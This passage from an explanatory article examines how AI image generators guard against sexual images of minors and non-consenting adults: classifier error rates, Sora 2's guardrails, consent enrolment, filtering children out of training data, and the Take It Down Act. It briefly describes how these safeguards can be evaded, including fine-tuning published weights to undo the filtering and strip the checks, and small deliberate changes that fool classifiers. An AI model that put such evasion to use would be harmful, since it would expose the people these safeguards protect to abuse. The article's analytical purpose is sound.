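If Gemini had a recall of 90% and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pictures, the true share would be (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 1.1%. About half of the roughly 400 flags in a sample of 20,000 would then be wrong. If Gemini wrongly flagged 2% of the other pictures, the true share would be zero, because mistakes would account for every flag.

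| Wrongful-flag rate | True share if recall is 90% | True share if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

These error rates are illustrative, since the report doesn't measure Gemini's recall or wrongful-flag rate on minors. But 90% recall may be too high an estimate. The median apparent age of the women in the sample was 22.5. Many were therefore close to the cut-off, and a typical age estimator would have judged a fair number of them to be 18 or younger. Gemini put only 2% of the images in that group. It may have been biased against giving such low ages, in which case it probably missed many older teenagers.

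The same correction hardly affects the share of sexualised images, because they were so common. With an observed share of 65%, a recall of 95% and a wrongful-flag rate of 5%, the true share would be 67%.

Manual review can remove wrongful flags. Bouchaud reviewed the images Gemini had flagged and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. This figure is much more reliable than the 2% as a count of sexualised images of minors, though Bouchaud was also judging age from appearance. It is less than a third of the CCDH's 0.5%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge, and the CCDH counted sexual poses as well as clothing.

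A reviewer who checks only the images that Gemini flagged can't tell how many it missed. To estimate that number, the reviewer would also have to check a random sample of the roughly 19,600 images it didn't flag. If a sample of 1,000 included just two sexualised images of minors, the estimate for all 19,600 would be about 39, and the 30 that Bouchaud found would be fewer than half of the total.

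## Safeguards that depend less on judging the image

A company can avoid some classifier errors by giving its software an easier classification task, or by asking a person who knows the answer. But it then usually refuses more lawful pictures or finds out about harm later.

### Refusing a whole category

A service that refuses sexual images of any photorealistic person doesn't have to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, or an actress from a stranger who looks like her. It still has to judge whether an image is sexual and whether it is photorealistic.

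This example assumes that all million pictures on the earlier hypothetical service are photorealistic. The sexual-content classifier flags 90% of sexual pictures and 2% of others. The table compares a rule that needs both a sexual score and an under-age score with one that needs only the sexual score.

| Rule | Sexual, minor (100) | Sexual, adult (49,900) | Not sexual (950,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
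| Block if sexual and under-age | 81 blocked | 4,491 blocked | 4,300 blocked |
| Block if sexual | 90 blocked | 44,910 blocked | 19,000 blocked |

The broader rule blocks nine more of the 100 illegal images, because an age error can no longer let one through. It also blocks ten times as many lawful sexual pictures of adults, which seriously harms performers and photographers who make their living from them. The company must still judge age before reporting an image to the authorities, but it can do so after blocking it.

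Refusing every upload that shows a photorealistic person is simpler still, because the software doesn't have to judge whether anything is sexual. In OpenAI's test of its classifier for GPT-4o's image generator, a rule against all people would have let through at most about 20 children, compared with about 33 under a rule against children only. The difference would have been larger for adults. The classifier correctly labelled more than 700 of the 919 adults, so under the children-only rule users could have edited those photographs without any evidence that the adults had agreed. A rule against all people would have stopped nearly all such edits, including those people wanted to make to pictures of themselves.

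Sora 2 launched in September 2025 with restrictions of this kind. OpenAI limited uploads of photorealistic people and restricted all video uploads. It also ran classifiers, including some meant to prevent nudity or "racy" output when a video showed a real person who had consented to appear. OpenAI tested these guardrails on a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, using prompts that outside testers had written to cause violations. Among videos that used a real person's likeness, the guardrails missed 1.6% of the unsafe sexual ones and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the acceptable ones. For other videos, the rates were 4.0% and 3.8%. The error rates may have been lower for videos of real people simply because those prompts were easier to judge.

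A broad rule also has to be enforced, and OpenAI sometimes failed to enforce its own. The American law firm Romano Law reports that the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness appeared in Sora 2 videos even though OpenAI required people to opt in. According to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI cracked down on videos of figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested. Users also complained that OpenAI blocked too much. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that, about a week after the launch, people were struggling to generate anything without a violation notice. Copyright was a large part of that dispute, so it's unclear from the complaints how much the rules on depicting people contributed to the problem.

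OpenAI later relaxed the upload rule. *Creating with Sora safely*, dated 23 March 2026, says users could upload pictures of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. This replaces a judgement that software can't make with a statement from the uploader, who may be lying. The change also brought age estimation back, because OpenAI applied stricter limits to pictures of children and "young-looking persons". On 24 March, the company announced that it was closing the Sora app, and the product ended on 26 April.

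Companies can adopt broad rules for their own products more easily than a government can impose them on everyone. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block it, arguing that it is unconstitutional. In July 2026, the technology writer Mike Masnick called the law "ridiculously overbroad", though he condemns both nudification apps and the use of Grok for sexualised edits.

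### Enrolling people who consent

People can record their consent in advance, so that software doesn't have to infer it. Sora 2's users could enrol their face and voice in a feature first called cameo and later characters. They chose who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that featured them, including other users' drafts. When someone requested a video of an enrolled person, the request identified that person, so the software didn't have to search a gallery of strangers.

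Permission to use a face doesn't extend to everything someone might do with it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. She found many videos on the same theme on the stranger's profile and recognised it as fetish content. A nudity detector would not have caught the video because it contained no nudity. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he finds it hard to imagine a classifier that could prevent this, given how many fetishes there are. By March 2026 enrolled users could turn on a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance, which might have stopped that particular video.

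YouTube uses enrolment to find altered videos after upload. To enrol, an adult provides a government identity document and a short video of their face, from which YouTube makes a template. Its software scans each new upload once and shows the enrolled person any likely matches. That person can say whether the face is really theirs and whether they agreed to the video.

The number of false matches still depends on how many faces the software checks. If it compared ten million faces a day with one woman's template, at a false match rate of one in a million, she would find about ten strangers a day in her list. That would be a nuisance, but she could dismiss them. YouTube also warns that the list may include unaltered footage and that the tool can miss altered videos.

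Errors became more serious in August 2026, when a match could first lead to a claim that blocks a video completely. An uploader can dispute a claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it, or that the claimed content isn't in it (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). The last ground lets uploaders contest a false match. A removal request from an enrolled person doesn't guarantee removal, as Axios noted when YouTube extended the tool to some politicians and journalists in March (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026).

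YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to all adult creators in May and added voice matching in September, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). Net Influencer reports that YouTube has called the number of removal requests from creators "very small" and said most of the matches were fairly benign. The low number of requests could mean that harmful fakes of these creators are rare on YouTube, or that the tool misses most of them.

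Neither company's feature protects people who haven't enrolled. Cranston had not opted in to Sora 2, and his likeness appeared anyway. YouTube's software discards the data on any face that doesn't match an enrolled person, which protects bystanders' privacy but also means it can't warn them. Children can't enrol. The tool doesn't scan older videos, so someone who first hears of it because a fake of them is circulating has to report that video themselves. TikTok's version covers fewer people, since it is for politicians and government officials. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) describes its launch in November.

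Enrolment also requires people to hand over sensitive data. YouTube keeps the face video, the template and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they turn the feature off.

### Removing pictures from the training data

A developer can also try to build a generator that cannot make the forbidden image. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on both pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if known CSAM was removed from its training data. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training collection that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

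Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned web pictures. The best one found 94% of the children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. If 7% of a billion training pictures show children, a filter that misses 6% of them leaves more than four million in the data. So this safeguard also depends on a classifier, although the developer can run it before release and doesn't need an answer within seconds.

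The team then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered collections. Because testing for CSAM would have been illegal, they tested whether each model could generate a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the pictures. The filter removed 27% of one collection, but an estimated 9,800 or more pictures of children remained in it. Filtering made it harder to generate a child wearing glasses, but the models trained on filtered data still did so with high probability within 12 requests. The children they generated looked at least six years older than those from the models trained on unfiltered data.

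Further training undid most of the protection. The retrained models needed roughly as few requests as the unfiltered ones, and the children looked only about two years too old. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested the model on a cartoon character it had never seen. After further training, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to models whose weights it publishes. (The weights are the numbers a network learns in training.) Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and leave out the checks on prompts and finished images, since those are separate programs.

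The team acknowledges that a child wearing glasses is an imperfect substitute for CSAM. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, but this probably makes filtering look more effective than it is, because more images of children would remain in a larger collection at the same detection rate. On the other hand, they tested filtering alone, whereas on a company's own service each extra request gives the other guardrails another chance to catch the user.

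Removing images of children from the training data doesn't protect adults from someone turning their photos into fake nudes. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove sexual images, which are harder to define than images of children. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that a sexual-content classifier scored highly, but later studies found that the model could still generate explicit images. Removing images of people altogether worked better for GLIDE, an older model. Its developers couldn't get it to draw a person, but few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

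Even the narrower filter changed the images the models generated. The filtered models produced older-looking women for the prompt "mother", and one of them was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures had children in them.

### Review, account patterns and reports

A human reviewer can use evidence that wasn't available when the classifier judged an image, such as the messages around it and the user's other uploads. That context helps more than the reviewer's own estimate of age, since even experts in physical maturity mistook most of the young-looking women in Rosenbloom's experiment for minors. But review is slow. At a minute per picture, checking the 10,094 flags in the first section's example would take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, to find 95 violations. OpenAI said it focused human review of Sora's feed on the harms with the highest impact.

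Counting flags across a whole account can make a mediocre classifier much more useful. Suppose a classifier catches 87.5% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable images, and its errors are independent. A user who makes 100 acceptable images has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so suspending accounts after a single flag would suspend most such users. Their chance of five or more flags is about 0.3%, while someone who makes ten violating images has a 99.9% chance of reaching five.

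The errors aren't really independent, however. An adult who looks 16 may get a flag on every picture she posts of herself, and counting flags would make her look like a persistent offender. A company that acts on patterns needs to give users a way to respond, as OpenAI said it did on Sora 2.

Reports to the authorities can lead to prosecution. On the technology site Techdirt, Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn cover the arrests of several people accused of using Grok to produce CSAM. Some of the arrests followed reports from X to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Arrests may deter other users, but they come after the images have been made.

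### Removal within 48 hours

Under the US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, the person in the picture starts the removal process by identifying the image, stating a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and giving contact details, according to the National Law Review. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The law firm blog Inside Privacy describes this duty as covering identical copies. Hash matching can find those, but the person may have to file another report if someone generates a new fake.

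This procedure doesn't require software to estimate anyone's age or infer consent from an image. But the person depicted has to find the image first, and the platform still has to decide whether the request is valid. Someone could also file a false request against a lawful picture. The Act protects platforms that remove content in good faith, while a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty, so a cautious platform has good reason to remove whatever people report.

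The platform duties took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces them and runs a complaints website, which it announced that month (FTC, 2026). Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the agency's guidance (FTC, 2026). Before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

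The agency started with smaller targets, sending warning letters within days to 12 "nudify" websites that appeared to have no removal process (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). The agency stated in the letters that they were not a formal finding that the sites had broken the law (FTC). NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the Act, also reports the first seizures of web domains under it (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*). In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people still waiting for removal after 48 hours.

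This shows that the agency is active, but a better test of the law would be how many people asked for a removal and got it in time. Even a removal within 48 hours leaves time for other people to copy the image, and some may keep it where no platform can find it.

### The dispute over relying on classifiers

At the recall OpenAI measured for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt and image checks together would stop 961,000 of every million violating images. It would be foolish to scrap classifiers because of the other 39,000, and human reviewers couldn't replace them at that scale.

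The defenders also expect the software to keep improving, and some of it has. At a challenge age of 25, the best age estimator in NIST's August 2025 results passed fewer than half as many 17-year-olds as the best one in the first report. But it also challenged nearly every 18-year-old, so it could hardly distinguish the two ages. Detectors of generated images can get worse if nobody retrains them.

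Critics object specifically to offering a high-risk feature because a classifier is supposed to make it safe. They compare the product with one that lacks the feature, while defenders compare it with one that lacks the classifier, so both can be right.

The critics' comparison has to include the extra attempts a feature attracts. Grok's public account posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. If the share of violating requests had stayed the same, a new guardrail would have had to stop about 93% of the violations to keep their number from rising. Average miss rates also don't account for users who try to defeat the classifier, and small deliberate changes can fool some classifiers almost every time.

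A company that refuses to offer a feature still needs classifiers, because its software has to recognise which requests and uploads to refuse. Some errors also do more harm than others. An adult loses very little if a guardrail mistakenly refuses to turn her portrait into a cartoon, but if it lets someone make a nude image from her photograph, she may not be able to remove every copy. The critics' case is therefore much stronger for sexualised edits of uploaded photographs than for image generation in general.

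A company would at least need to publish its classifier's miss rates for sexual images of real people and of minors before it could use the classifier to justify such edits.
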